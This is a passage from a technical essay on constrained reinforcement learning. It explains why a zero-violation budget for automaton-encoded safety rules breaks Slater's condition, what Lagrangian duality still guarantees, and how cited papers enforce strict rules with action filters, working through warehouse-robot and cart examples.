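# Zero-violation budgets and the loss of Slater's condition when safety rules become costs in constrained reinforcement learning

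## Safety rules as costs, and what Slater's condition says

In constrained reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. The agent might steer a robot or set the dose of a drug. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it has only the reward to maximise. Researchers add a cost when some behaviour is unacceptable however much reward it earns. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists torque limits on robot arms, the distance a car must keep from other objects, and pressure limits in chemical plants, where a single breach can cause an explosion.

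Many such requirements are rules that the agent must never break. A simple machine called a finite automaton can detect breaches and assign a cost of 1 to each, and the obvious limit on the total cost is zero. But most of the mathematical theory of constrained reinforcement learning assumes Slater's condition, which requires that some way of behaving keeps the cost strictly below the limit. This is impossible when the limit is zero, because a sum of zeros and ones can't be negative. The standard guarantees therefore do not apply to the most natural way of writing a strict safety rule. The proof takes only two lines, but it is harder to work out how much the result matters, because part of the theory survives without the assumption and several families of algorithms do not need it.

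### Constrained Markov decision processes

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π, assigns to each state a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a random sequence of states and actions, a trajectory, and the policy's expected reward is the average over trajectories of the summed rewards:

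J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. A value below 1 gives later steps less weight. With γ = 1, all steps count equally, which makes sense when every run, or episode, ends.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second number for each step, the cost c, and its expected total J_c(π) has the same form as J_r(π). Eitan Altman set out the theory in a book of 1999. The problem is to

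maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. A policy that meets the constraint is feasible.

The constraint applies to the average cost. With a budget of 5, a policy that has a cost of 0 in nine episodes and 50 in the tenth is feasible. The best policy may therefore have to randomise. Suppose a robot can take a short route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a long route, with a reward of 6 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.3. The robot would exceed the budget if it always took the short route and would use none of it if it always took the long one. The best policy takes the short route with probability 0.3, for an average reward of 7.2.

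### A rule that depends on the past

Suppose a warehouse robot must not enter a corridor after an alarm sounds until the all-clear is given. A cost based only on the robot's position cannot express this rule, because whether the robot may enter depends on whether an earlier alarm is still in force.

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a general construction for such rules. A translation function turns each step of the MDP into a symbol from a small alphabet. A deterministic finite automaton reads these symbols one by one. It has a finite number of states, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. A cost assignment attaches a number to each automaton state. For the warehouse, the symbols are "alarm", "all-clear", "enter" and "other", and the automaton's three states are Clear, Alarm and Violated. The automaton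 begins each episode in Clear and moves as follows.

| Current state | "alarm" | "all-clear" | "enter" | "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Alarm | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Alarm | Alarm | Clear | Violated, cost 1 | Alarm |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The sequence "enter, alarm, other, enter" takes the automaton from Clear to Clear, then to Alarm, where it stays for one step, and finally to Violated, at a cost of 1. If an all-clear comes before the second entry, the cost is 0. The choice of symbols also settles cases that the English sentence leaves open. The translation function outputs "enter" only when the robot crosses from outside to inside, so a robot that is already in the corridor when the alarm sounds pays nothing for staying there or for leaving. (For simplicity, the alarm never changes in the same step as the robot crosses the threshold, so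 one symbol per step is enough.)

The agent needs to know both its own position and the automaton's state, which together form the product state. With 400 positions on the warehouse floor and three automaton states, there are up to 1,200 product states. A policy can then choose different actions in "at the doorway, Clear" and "at the doorway, Alarm", because they are different states. Using product states turns a rule about history into a rule about the current step. The automaton cost is 1 on the step that takes the automaton into Violated and 0 on every other step, and the result is an ordinary CMDP.

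### What the total cost measures

The table has no transition out of Violated, so without discounting, the total cost of an episode is 1 if the robot breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. J_c is then exactly the probability of a violation. A designer can instead let the automaton continue as if it were in Alarm after each violation, so that every further forbidden entry adds another cost of 1. J_c is then the expected number of violations. If a policy breaks the rule in one episode out of a hundred, and makes five forbidden entries in each such episode, J_c is 0.01 under the first convention and 0.05 under the second. The expected number is never smaller than the probability, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this inequality to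 show that a budget on the expected count is a conservative substitute for a limit on the violation probability.

Discounting, by contrast, can make J_c smaller than the probability of a violation. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 200 adds only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, to the total. A robot that breaks the rule at that step in one episode out of ten has a J_c of about 0.013, although its violation probability is 0.1. Anyone who sets a positive budget has to allow for this, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a correction that restores the intended probability but makes the constraint more conservative.

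But for a "never" rule, any positive budget permits something the rule forbids. Under the first convention and without discounting, d = 0.01 lets the robot enter the corridor during an alarm in one episode out of a hundred, and an agent that maximises reward will use that allowance whenever doing so increases its reward. Quint and colleagues accordingly treat strict safety constraints as a limit of zero on the number of violations.

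The difficulties with counting and discounting disappear at d = 0. J_c is a sum over time steps, in which the term for step t is γᵗ times the probability of a violation at that step. No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Since γᵗ is positive, every violation probability must then be zero, and the robot complies with the rule with probability one. Conversely, a policy that complies with probability one has J_c = 0. This holds for every discount factor above 0 and under both conventions. The constraint on an average is therefore equivalent to an almost-sure constraint, which must hold on every trajectory apart from a set of probability zero.

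Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use this equivalence in a slightly wider setting. They allow a fixed number of units of damage per trajectory, add the remaining allowance to the state, and signal failure only when the agent suffers damage with no allowance left. Failure then has probability zero exactly when the expected total of the failure signal is zero. So a rule such as "at most three entries" also leads to a zero budget, once a counter replaces the three-state automaton.

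The equivalence also simplifies the choice of how to write a constraint. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven ways, including limits on the expected total cost, on the expected cost at each step, on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, and on the cost along almost every trajectory. They note that the almost-sure versions usually give more safety and less reward. In general the seven define different problems, but if the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and every threshold is zero, they all allow the same policies, by the argument just given.

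A constraint with threshold 0 can still have a positive budget for violations. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a threshold of 0, but its cost can be positive or negative. In an episode of T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has cost 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has cost −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, these add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the constraint is a budget of δ on the number of unsafe steps, and a policy that avoids unsafe states satisfies it with slack δ. The discussion below depends on having both a zero budget and a cost that is never negative.

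### The Lagrangian and its dual

Algorithms for CMDPs commonly replace the constraint with a price. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and the multiplier λ is the price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, finding the policy that maximises L is an ordinary MDP in which each step earns r − λc, because the remaining term λd does not depend on the policy. Any method for unconstrained reinforcement learning can solve it. Let g(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy attains at price λ. This is the dual function.

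For every feasible policy, J_c(π) − d is zero or negative, so subtracting λ ≥ 0 times that amount cannot make L smaller than J_r(π). Hence, for every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on J_r*, the best reward that any feasible policy attains. This is called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. The difference between that bound and J_r* is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero.

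Of the two routes above, the short one contributes 10 − λ and the long one 6, so g(λ) is the larger of these two numbers plus 0.3λ. The short route is better below λ = 4, where g falls as λ rises, and the long route is better above it, where g rises. The minimum of g, at λ = 4, is 7.2. This is also the best reward within the budget, so there is no duality gap. But both routes are equally good for the Lagrangian at λ = 4, so knowing λ isn't enough to work out that the robot should take the short one three times out of ten. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) make the general point in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can be optimal at the best λ without solving the constrained problem.

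Strong duality is less obvious than the example suggests, because J_r and J_c are complicated functions of the action probabilities and the CMDP is not convex in those variables. Chen and colleagues explain intuitively why it holds. If the agent draws a whole policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, the expected reward and cost are linear in the probabilities of the draw. The classical minimax theorem then lets us swap the order of maximising over policies and minimising over Lagrange multipliers. Citing Altman, they add that strong duality always holds for CMDPs with a finite number of states and actions. That statement does not require Slater's condition.

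To find the price in practice, algorithms adjust it step by step:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d) ),

where η is a small step size and π is the current policy. The price rises while the measured cost exceeds the budget and falls while the cost is below it. The name of the method, dual ascent, comes from problems in which the agent minimises a cost and the dual is a maximisation; in the reward form used here the same step moves g downwards. Some methods solve the whole MDP again after each change of price. Chen and colleagues instead alternate one improvement of the policy with one change of the price, and they prove that after T rounds both the shortfall in performance and the constraint violation are of order log(T)/√T. With an automaton cost and d = 0, the bracket in the update is never negative, so the price can rise but never fall, which matters a good deal when violations are rare.

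### Slater's condition and its failure at a zero budget

Slater's condition is the assumption that some policy π̄ is strictly feasible, meaning J_c(π̄) < d. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes it as requiring some policy to "satisfy the constraint with a slackness". The Slater margin ζ is the largest slack any policy can achieve, which is the maximum of d − J_c(π) over all policies. Slater's condition holds exactly when ζ is positive. In the example of the two routes, the long route has zero cost and the budget is 0.3, so ζ = 0.3.

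For an automaton cost with d = 0, the condition fails:

1. Every step costs 0 or 1, so J_c(π) ≥ 0 for every policy π.
2. A strictly feasible policy would need J_c(π) < d = 0, so none exists.

The proof does not depend on the transition probabilities, the reward or the particular rule, so it applies to any environment and any rule that can be compiled into such a cost. It holds even when there are many safe policies. The warehouse robot can stay at its charging station, take the long way round, wait at the doorway for the all-clear, or mix these in any proportion, and each of these policies has a J_c of exactly 0. A robot that parks fifty metres from the threshold has no more slack than one that stops a centimetre from it, because the cost records only breaches.

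At a zero budget, Slater's condition fails whether or not any policy can obey the rule. Suppose that a conveyor belt carries the robot into the corridor during an alarm in 2% of episodes, whatever the robot does. Then J_c is at least 0.02 for every policy, the Slater margin at d = 0 is −0.02, and the constrained problem has no solution. For a multiplier λ, the dual function g is at most the largest possible reward minus 0.02λ, so g falls without limit as λ grows, and dual ascent raises λ forever. Without the belt, the margin is 0 and an optimal feasible policy exists. Because Slater's condition fails in both cases, its failure doesn't show whether the robot can obey the rule, and an engineer has to establish that separately. Kushwaha and colleagues make the usual assumption that the set of feasible policies is non-empty.

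### What the condition supplies

In the usual theory, a strictly feasible policy guarantees that the dual problem has a finite solution λ*, and it also gives a limit on the size of λ*:

λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π̄)) / (d − J_c(π̄)).

The numerator is the reward that the agent gives up by following the strictly feasible policy π̄ instead of the best feasible one, and the denominator is the margin of π̄. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove the bound for a problem in which a utility must stay above a threshold. With the signs turned round for costs, the derivation runs as follows. By strong duality, g(λ*) = J_r*. Since g(λ*) is the largest value of the Lagrangian at price λ*, it is at least the value that π̄ attains:

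J_r* = g(λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ* (d − J_c(π̄)).

Subtracting J_r(π̄) from both sides and dividing by the positive margin gives the bound. For the two routes, with the long route as π̄, the bound is (7.2 − 6)/0.3 = 4, which equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

Papers often use a cruder version of this bound that does not require knowing the rewards of particular policies. If each of the H steps of an episode earns between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most H, so λ* is at most H divided by the margin. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) uses this form. For an episode of 100 steps and a margin of 0.01, the bound is 10,000.

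Algorithms and proofs use these ceilings directly. Chen and colleagues confine the Lagrange multiplier to a bounded region after every update, and they set the size of that region using an upper bound on λ*. Their convergence proof needs this restriction because an unbounded multiplier would allow unbounded steps. The margin also governs how fast an agent can learn safely. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) studies an agent that starts from a known strictly feasible policy and must respect its budget in every episode of training. Regret is the agent's total loss over T episodes beyond that of the best feasible policy. If the starting policy has margin m, the paper's algorithm achieves regret of order √T/ζ + 1/(mζ), up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that no safe algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. That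 worst case is over a broad class of CMDPs, not automaton costs specifically, but it shows that the division by ζ is not just an artefact of a loose proof. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) has a condition that requires the margin to be at least T^(−1/8) · H · √112 for a single constraint. Even the largest conceivable margin, H, satisfies this only after 112⁴ episodes, or about 157 million, and a margin of zero never satisfies it.

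The literature treats the assumption as routine. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) describes a feasible policy with a positive margin as standard in this kind of analysis. Ding and colleagues call the condition "mild in practice" because one usually knows a strictly feasible policy in advance, and Chen and colleagues write that it "holds trivially" for many practical problems. That is fair for their inventory planning problems, where a buyer can always stay below the spending limit by ordering less. But no policy can stay below a zero-violation budget, because the number of violations can't be negative. The same obstacle appears when one rewrites the warehouse rule in the form that Ding and colleagues use, with a utility of 1 for every step without a violation. The discounted utility must then reach 1/(1 − γ), its largest possible value.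 Their problem definition allows this threshold, but no policy can exceed it, so their Slater condition fails.

At d = 0, the derivation of the bound works until its last step. If π̄ is any policy that obeys the rule, its margin is 0 and the inequality becomes J_r* ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ* · 0. This holds for every value of the multiplier, so it gives no upper bound on λ*. λ* may still be finite, because Slater's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a finite optimal multiplier, and strong duality in finite CMDPs holds without it. Whether a finite multiplier can enforce a zero budget therefore depends on how much reward the agent can gain for each small increase in the probability of a violation.

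## Formal language constrained MDPs: a budget of 25 for one method, zero for another

Quint and colleagues, whose construction the warehouse example follows, tested it at two kinds of budget. In one set of experiments, the agent is allowed an average of 25 violations per episode, and a multiplier sets the penalty for each. For strict rules, where the budget is zero, they drop the multiplier and block any action that would break the rule on the next step. They give the practical reason that blocking ensures a violation cannot happen, but zero is also exactly the budget at which Slater's condition fails.

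### A rule against dithering

One of the paper's rules forbids dithering, which means going left, right, left, right (or the reverse) in four consecutive steps. Quint and colleagues applied it to Atari video games and to robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where a negative force on a joint counts as left and a positive one as right.

An automaton for this rule must track how far the current alternation has gone. Eight states are enough: Start, L, LR, LRL, R, RL, RLR and Violated. Any action other than left or right leads back to Start. The automaton processes the sequence "left, left, right, left, right" as follows.

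| Step | Action | New automaton state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | L | 0 |
| 2 | left | L | 0 |
| 3 | right | LR | 0 |
| 4 | left | LRL | 0 |
| 5 | right | Violated | 1 |

The second "left" keeps the automaton in L because that action could begin a forbidden pattern, as it does here. If the agent paused at step 5, the automaton would return to Start at no cost. An agent could therefore repeat "left, right, left, pause" forever without breaking the rule as written.

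Quint and colleagues give the policy the automaton state as a one-hot vector. For this automaton, the vector has eight numbers, with a 1 for the current state and 0s elsewhere. A small learned layer compresses the vector to three numbers before it enters the main network.

### A cost that rises before the violation

If only Violated has a cost, the agent gets no warning in LR or LRL. To make violations rare, the designer may need a large penalty relative to the reward. Quint and colleagues point out that the agent can then settle early in training on a policy more cautious than the rule requires, and so explore less.

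Their remedy adds a smaller cost for approaching a violation and refunds it when the agent backs away. If G is the original cost and q the automaton state, the new cost is

G′(q_{t−1}, q_t) = G(q_t) + β ( γΦ(q_t) − Φ(q_{t−1}) ),

where β sets the size of the addition and the potential Φ measures how close a violation is:

Φ(q) = (1/2)^( E[t_v(q)] / t_base ).

Here t_v(q) is the number of steps from automaton state q to the next violation. The algorithm estimates its average from recent episodes. The reference time t_base is the length of an episode divided by the budget d.

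Suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps and d = 25, so t_base is 40, and that a violation follows after an average of 80 steps from Start or LR and 40 from LRL. The potentials are then 0.25 for Start and LR and 0.5 for LRL. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, moving from LR to LRL adds 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.245 to the cost. Pausing in LRL, which leads back to Start, changes the cost by 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.2525, a reduction.

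These additions cancel along a trajectory, except for a term from the first state and a discounted term from the last. In a long episode the last term is close to zero, which leaves roughly −βΦ(q₀), and this is the same for every policy. The additions therefore do not change which policy is best, a property that Quint and colleagues take from a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

The new cost can be negative on a single step, but it does not restore Slater's condition. If every policy's total cost falls by βΦ(q₀), the budget must fall by the same amount to keep the constraint the same, and policies that obey the rule still meet it exactly, with no slack. Leaving the budget at zero would allow violations with a total original cost of up to βΦ(q₀), or 0.25 in the example.

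The recipe for t_base also divides by zero at d = 0. As d shrinks towards zero, t_base grows without limit. For a policy that still breaks the rule now and then, every potential approaches 1 and the addition approaches the same small constant on every step, so it gives less warning as the budget tightens. Quint and colleagues found that the exact choice of t_base mattered little, so a designer could pick another value at d = 0.

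### The experiments with a budget of 25

Quint and colleagues tested the multiplier in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box, and incurs a cost of 1 on each step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area. Quint and colleagues combined two robots (Point and Car), the three tasks and two obstacle densities into twelve environments. A robot that stands still in a clear spot should have a cost far below 25, so strictly feasible policies exist, as the usual theory requires.

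The learning algorithm was PPO-Lagrangian, which combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes the policy in small steps, with a multiplier that adapts during training. One version of the agent received the automaton state and the other did not. The automaton's symbols were ten levels of distance to the nearest hazard. A ban on touching hazards needs no memory, so the automaton state probably helps here by giving the network a ready-made measure of danger.

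Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result with the automaton state, then without it. Return and violation are averages over the last 25 episodes of training, and the cost rate covers all of training. All numbers are relative to unconstrained PPO, which scores 1.

| Environment | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal1 | 0.750 / 0.918 | 0.427 / 0.925 | 0.281 / 0.503 |
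| Point-Goal2 | 0.195 / 0.021 | 0.083 / 0.062 | 0.078 / 0.155 |
| Point-Button2 | 0.251 / 0.166 | 0.130 / 0.255 | 0.141 / 0.118 |
| Point-Push1 | 0.549 / 0.692 | 0.042 / 0.496 | 0.061 / 0.543 |
| Point-Push2 | 0.938 / 0.670 | 0.173 / 0.295 | 0.148 / 0.258 |
| Car-Button2 | 0.031 / 0.009 | 0.147 / 0.009 | 0.076 / 0.078 |
| Car-Push2 | 0.256 / 0.025 | 0.086 / 0.115 | 0.124 / 0.202 |

The clearest gain is in the cost rate, which was lower with the automaton state in eleven of the twelve environments. But return was also lower in five, and the final violation was higher in three. Quint and colleagues write that their method strictly dominates the baseline in six environments. That count matches the table if only return and cost rate are compared, but it falls to three (Point-Push2, Car-Goal1 and Car-Push2) if the final violation must also be no worse. The dominance rule comes from Ray and colleagues,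 who apply it only to agents that already meet the budget. The table has no error bars, and in Car-Button2 both agents' returns are close to zero.

It is also hard to tell how many agents met the budget. Ray and colleagues define violation as the excess over d, so 0 means success, and they report an average of 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian over eighteen environments. Quint and colleagues' baseline averages 0.28 over twelve of these. Even if its violation were zero in the other six, the average over all eighteen would be 0.19, so the formula or the set-up must differ.

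Quint and colleagues also varied the strength of a fixed penalty in Safety Gym. The automaton state helped at every strength in the environments they selected. The dense cost helped only when the penalty was small and violations were frequent, so it gave no benefit when the agent came closest to obeying the rule.

Their MuJoCo experiments used fixed penalties for violations and set no target for how many occurred. On Half Cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, a penalty of 10 per act of dithering raised the reward from 1,555 to 2,524 and cut violations from 83 to 62 per episode. A penalty of 1,000 still left 17 violations and reduced the reward to 639. On a simulated arm called Reacher, a penalty of 10 ended violations of a limit on joint effort and gave the best reward of any penalty tested. Whether some finite penalty can eliminate violations in principle depends on the trade-off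 between reward and violations, but the runner's results show that training can fall well short of zero violations even when the agent could always avoid them by its choice of action.

### Filtering actions at a budget of zero

For the hard version of the rules, Quint and colleagues used a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-run reward of each action and so ranks them. The filter works in three steps:

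1. Take the highest-ranked action and find the symbol that it would produce.
2. Feed that symbol to a copy of the automaton.
3. If the copy enters Violated, go back to step 1 with the next action in the ranking; otherwise carry out the action.

No cost enters the reward, so there is no multiplier to set and Slater's condition is irrelevant. However, the filter needs the symbol before the agent acts. This is easy for dithering, where the symbol is the action itself. In state LRL, the filter blocks "right" and permits every other action. It would be harder on a slippery warehouse floor, where the robot might slide into the corridor after choosing to stop.

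Quint and colleagues tested eight combinations of game and rule, with the filter active in training, in evaluation or in both. No violations occurred when it was active in evaluation, but the amount of reward lost depended on the rule. In Breakout, one rule requires the player to correct course when the paddle is more than ten pixels from the ball. The agent scored 218 with the filter on throughout. With the filter on only in training, the agent scored 282 and committed 0.11 violations per 100 steps. Quint and colleagues concede that ten pixels was too restrictive.

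Agents trained with the filter did not reliably learn to avoid violations without it. In Space Invaders, under a ban on moving the same way four times in a row, they committed 14.6 violations per 100 steps once the filter was removed, against 10.9 for an ordinary agent trained without a filter or penalty. This may be because an agent that never carries out a forbidden action gets no evidence about its consequences. But the effect depends heavily on the game. In Breakout, under the same ban, the agent trained with the filter committed 0.09 violations per 100 steps, against 13.6 for the ordinary agent. The authors see a slight benefit from filtering in training as well as in evaluation, with higher scores in five of the eight combinations, but most of these gains were smaller than the spread between runs.

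In all these tests, at least one action was always permitted, and the filter fails when none is. Suppose a cart is moving towards the edge of a loading dock and must not reach it. On each step the cart can brake, coast or accelerate, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, and it then moves forward by the new speed. It starts 6 metres from the edge at 3 metres per step.

| Step | Distance and speed before | Actions that pass the filter | Action taken | Distance and speed after |
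|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 3 | brake, coast, accelerate | coast | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3 | brake | brake | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | none | brake | 0, 1: violation |

If the cart had braked on all three steps, it would have stopped 3 metres from the edge. Coasting on step 1 made the violation certain two steps before it happened, but the filter allowed it because the cart was still 3 metres from the edge afterwards. Looking two steps ahead would not have helped, since the cart can still brake safely on step 2. In general, a cart at speed v can stop in time only if it is more than v(v − 1)/2 metres from the edge, so a faster cart needs a longer lookahead. This formula comes from the cart's physics and is not in the automaton. Quint and colleagues acknowledge that such rules need further lookahead or a model of the environment. An agent can also learn from its failures which actions make a violation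 unavoidable, as with the barrier functions of Castellano and colleagues.

### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) learns a filter that looks much further ahead. The designer writes a task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and software translates it into an automaton. The task can no longer succeed from some of the automaton's states. For each of the other states, the algorithm learns the condition that keeps the robot from entering one of these dead ends. The condition can change as the task proceeds. For example, a robot may have to stay out of a region only until it reaches its first goal.

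The method replaces the 0-or-1 cost with a signed safety value, which is positive while the condition holds and negative when the robot breaks it. One network predicts the reward from each action, and a second predicts the expected minimum of the safety value over the rest of the trajectory. The agent takes the most rewarding action whose predicted minimum is above 0, or the safest action if none qualifies. The method uses no multiplier; the λ in the paper's pseudocode is the rate at which the algorithm updates a second copy of each network.

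A limit of 0 on this expected minimum still allows violations. If an action leads to a minimum of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, its expected minimum is 0.8, so it passes the filter despite a 10% chance of a violation. The paper's claim that the final policy will, if possible, never incur any cost therefore requires an environment with little randomness. The signed value does allow slack, though, because a robot that keeps well clear of danger has a minimum above 0, whereas its violation count is 0 at any safe distance.

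The filter also looks only a limited number of steps ahead. The convergence proof lets a discount factor for safety approach 1, but Manganaris and colleagues stop it at 0.98 in the experiments. Suppose a violation is certain to happen in k steps, and the safety value is 1 until then and −1 at the violation. The ideal prediction is then 1 − 2 × 0.98^k, which is positive from k = 35 onwards, so the agent would treat an inevitable violation 35 steps away as safe. Looking 34 steps ahead is still a great improvement on looking one step ahead. For the cart that coasts towards the edge, the prediction would be about −0.9, and the filter would block the action.

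Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five training runs for each task. An episode counted as a success only if the robot satisfied the whole specification, including its goals. On the three tasks with safety conditions, the method's average success rates were between 60% and 100%. A hierarchical method with a penalty of 1,000 for each unsafe step succeeded between 0% and 15% of the time, and a method that ended the episode at a violation never exceeded 4%. The new method was not always dependable, because the 60% average had a standard deviation of 54.8 points across the five runs, which is possible only if three runs succeeded every time and two never did. Violations also still occur during training, when the agent takes a random action one time in ten without using either network. A policy for a robot arm in a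 storage cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and the team then ran it on the real arm.

None of the rival methods used an adaptive multiplier, because the authors left out standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which they said would need substantial changes to handle temporal logic. The closest comparison is a variant of their own method that predicts the discounted sum of costs instead of the minimum. It succeeded on 4.6% of the safety tasks, compared with 75.4% for the original, even though the authors picked the best of four cost limits (0, 10, 40 and 60). The variant permits only actions whose predicted total is below the limit. At a limit of 0, a perfectly accurate prediction would rule out every action, including safe ones, because a sum of non-negative costs can't be below zero.

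## Two small problems solved by hand: what duality keeps and what it loses

Quint and colleagues and Manganaris and colleagues enforced strict rules without a multiplier. Whether a multiplier could have done the same job depends on whether some finite value makes the penalty for every violation outweigh the reward gained. Many papers state strong duality together with Slater's condition, which fails at a zero budget (d = 0), so a reader could easily conclude that duality fails there too and that no finite multiplier is large enough. For example, *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) assumes Slater's condition and then cites Theorem 3.6 of Altman's 1999 book for strong duality, and Ding and colleagues do much the same. Chen and colleagues, however, cite the same theorem without assuming Slater's condition.

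In a finite problem without Slater's condition, the dual problem still gives exactly the best reward available under the rule, as long as at least one policy can obey it, and some finite multiplier enforces the rule. The only loss is that the optimal multipliers have no upper limit. With infinitely many states or actions, there may be no exact multiplier, and there may even be a duality gap.

### The edge of the budget-value function

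Let v(d) be the best expected reward a policy can obtain with an expected cost of at most d. This budget-value function never falls as d rises, because a larger budget permits every policy that a smaller one does. It is also concave, because the agent can randomize between policies. For example, if the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the best policy for a budget of 0 and the best policy for 0.02, its expected cost is at most 0.01 and its expected reward is the average of v(0) and v(0.02). So v(0.01) is at least that average.

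No policy has a negative number of violations, so v(d) is undefined for d < 0. If some policy can obey the rule, the graph of v starts at d = 0, and Slater's condition holds for every d > 0 but fails at d = 0. Lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago explain Slater's condition as a margin that keeps the problem feasible when the right-hand side of a constraint changes slightly. At d = 0 there is no such margin, because no policy can meet a tighter budget.

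A concave function is continuous and has finite slopes everywhere inside its domain. At the edge, it can start with a finite slope, rise vertically or jump, and all three can happen with a safety rule.

### Two routes: every price from 100 upwards is optimal

Suppose the alarm is on and the warehouse robot has a parcel to deliver. The long route earns 9 and never breaks the rule. A shortcut past the corridor earns 10, but with probability 0.01 the robot slips across the threshold. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its expected reward is 9 + p and its expected cost is 0.01p. A budget of d therefore allows p = 100d, and

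v(d) = 9 + 100d for 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.01,

after which v stays at 10. At d = 0, the Lagrangian is worth 9 on the long route and 10 − 0.01λ on the shortcut, so the dual function is

g(λ) = max( 9, 10 − 0.01λ ).

This falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 9 at λ = 100 and then stays level. Its minimum, 9, equals v(0), so there is no duality gap, and every λ ≥ 100 is an exact multiplier.

The multiplier of 100 is the shortcut's extra reward, 1, divided by its violation probability, 0.01. To deter any policy that violates the safety rule, the multiplier must be at least the policy's extra reward divided by its expected cost. With several such policies, it must be at least the largest of these ratios, which need not belong to the most dangerous policy. Suppose a second, reckless shortcut earns 12 and violates the rule with probability 0.2. The long route earns 9, so the reckless shortcut's ratio is 3/0.2 = 15. With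 a multiplier of 50, the reckless shortcut is worth 12 − 10 = 2, the original shortcut 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 and the long route 9. The robot gives up the reckless shortcut but still takes the original one. For the same extra reward, rarer violations require a larger multiplier. A shortcut with an extra reward of 1 and a violation probability of one in a million requires a multiplier of a million.

Discounting can raise the required multiplier further. With γ = 0.99, suppose an action earns an extra 1 immediately and leads to a violation with probability 0.01, but only 200 steps later. Its discounted cost is about 0.00134, so the required multiplier is about 746, compared with 100 without discounting.

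At λ = 100, the two routes have the same Lagrangian value, so a robot that maximises the Lagrangian may still take the shortcut, but at any higher λ it won't. More generally, when the budget is zero and the cost is non-negative, every maximiser of the Lagrangian solves the constrained problem if the multiplier is above the smallest exact one. To see why, let λ* be exact and let π maximise the Lagrangian at some λ > λ*. Since λ is also exact, J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) = v(0). Since λ* is exact, J_r(π) − λ*J_c(π) ≤ v(0). Subtracting the first from the second gives (λ − λ*)J_c(π) ≤ 0, so J_c(π) = 0 and π earns v(0). At a positive budget, by contrast, knowing the best multiplier does not determine how often to take each route.

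### Linear programming needs no strictly feasible policy

The two-route problem is easy because reward and cost are linear in p. In a larger finite problem, they are linear in the occupancy measure. For a given policy, ν(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a)ν(s, a) over all states and actions, and the total cost is the sum of c(s, a)ν(s, a). A table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies one balance equation for each state s′:

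Σ_a ν(s′, a) = ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) ν(s, a).

Here ρ(s′) is the probability that the agent starts in s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it moves there from s after action a. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (Chen, Zhang and Wen, 2022) uses these equations to write a CMDP as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Dividing ν(s, a) by the sum of ν over all actions in state s recovers the policy.

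If a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual also has one, and the two values are equal. Unlike the standard duality theorem for general convex problems, this result does not require a strictly feasible point, so a finite CMDP has strong duality and a finite optimal multiplier whenever some policy is feasible.

For the two routes, let x and y be the probabilities of the long route and the shortcut. The linear program is

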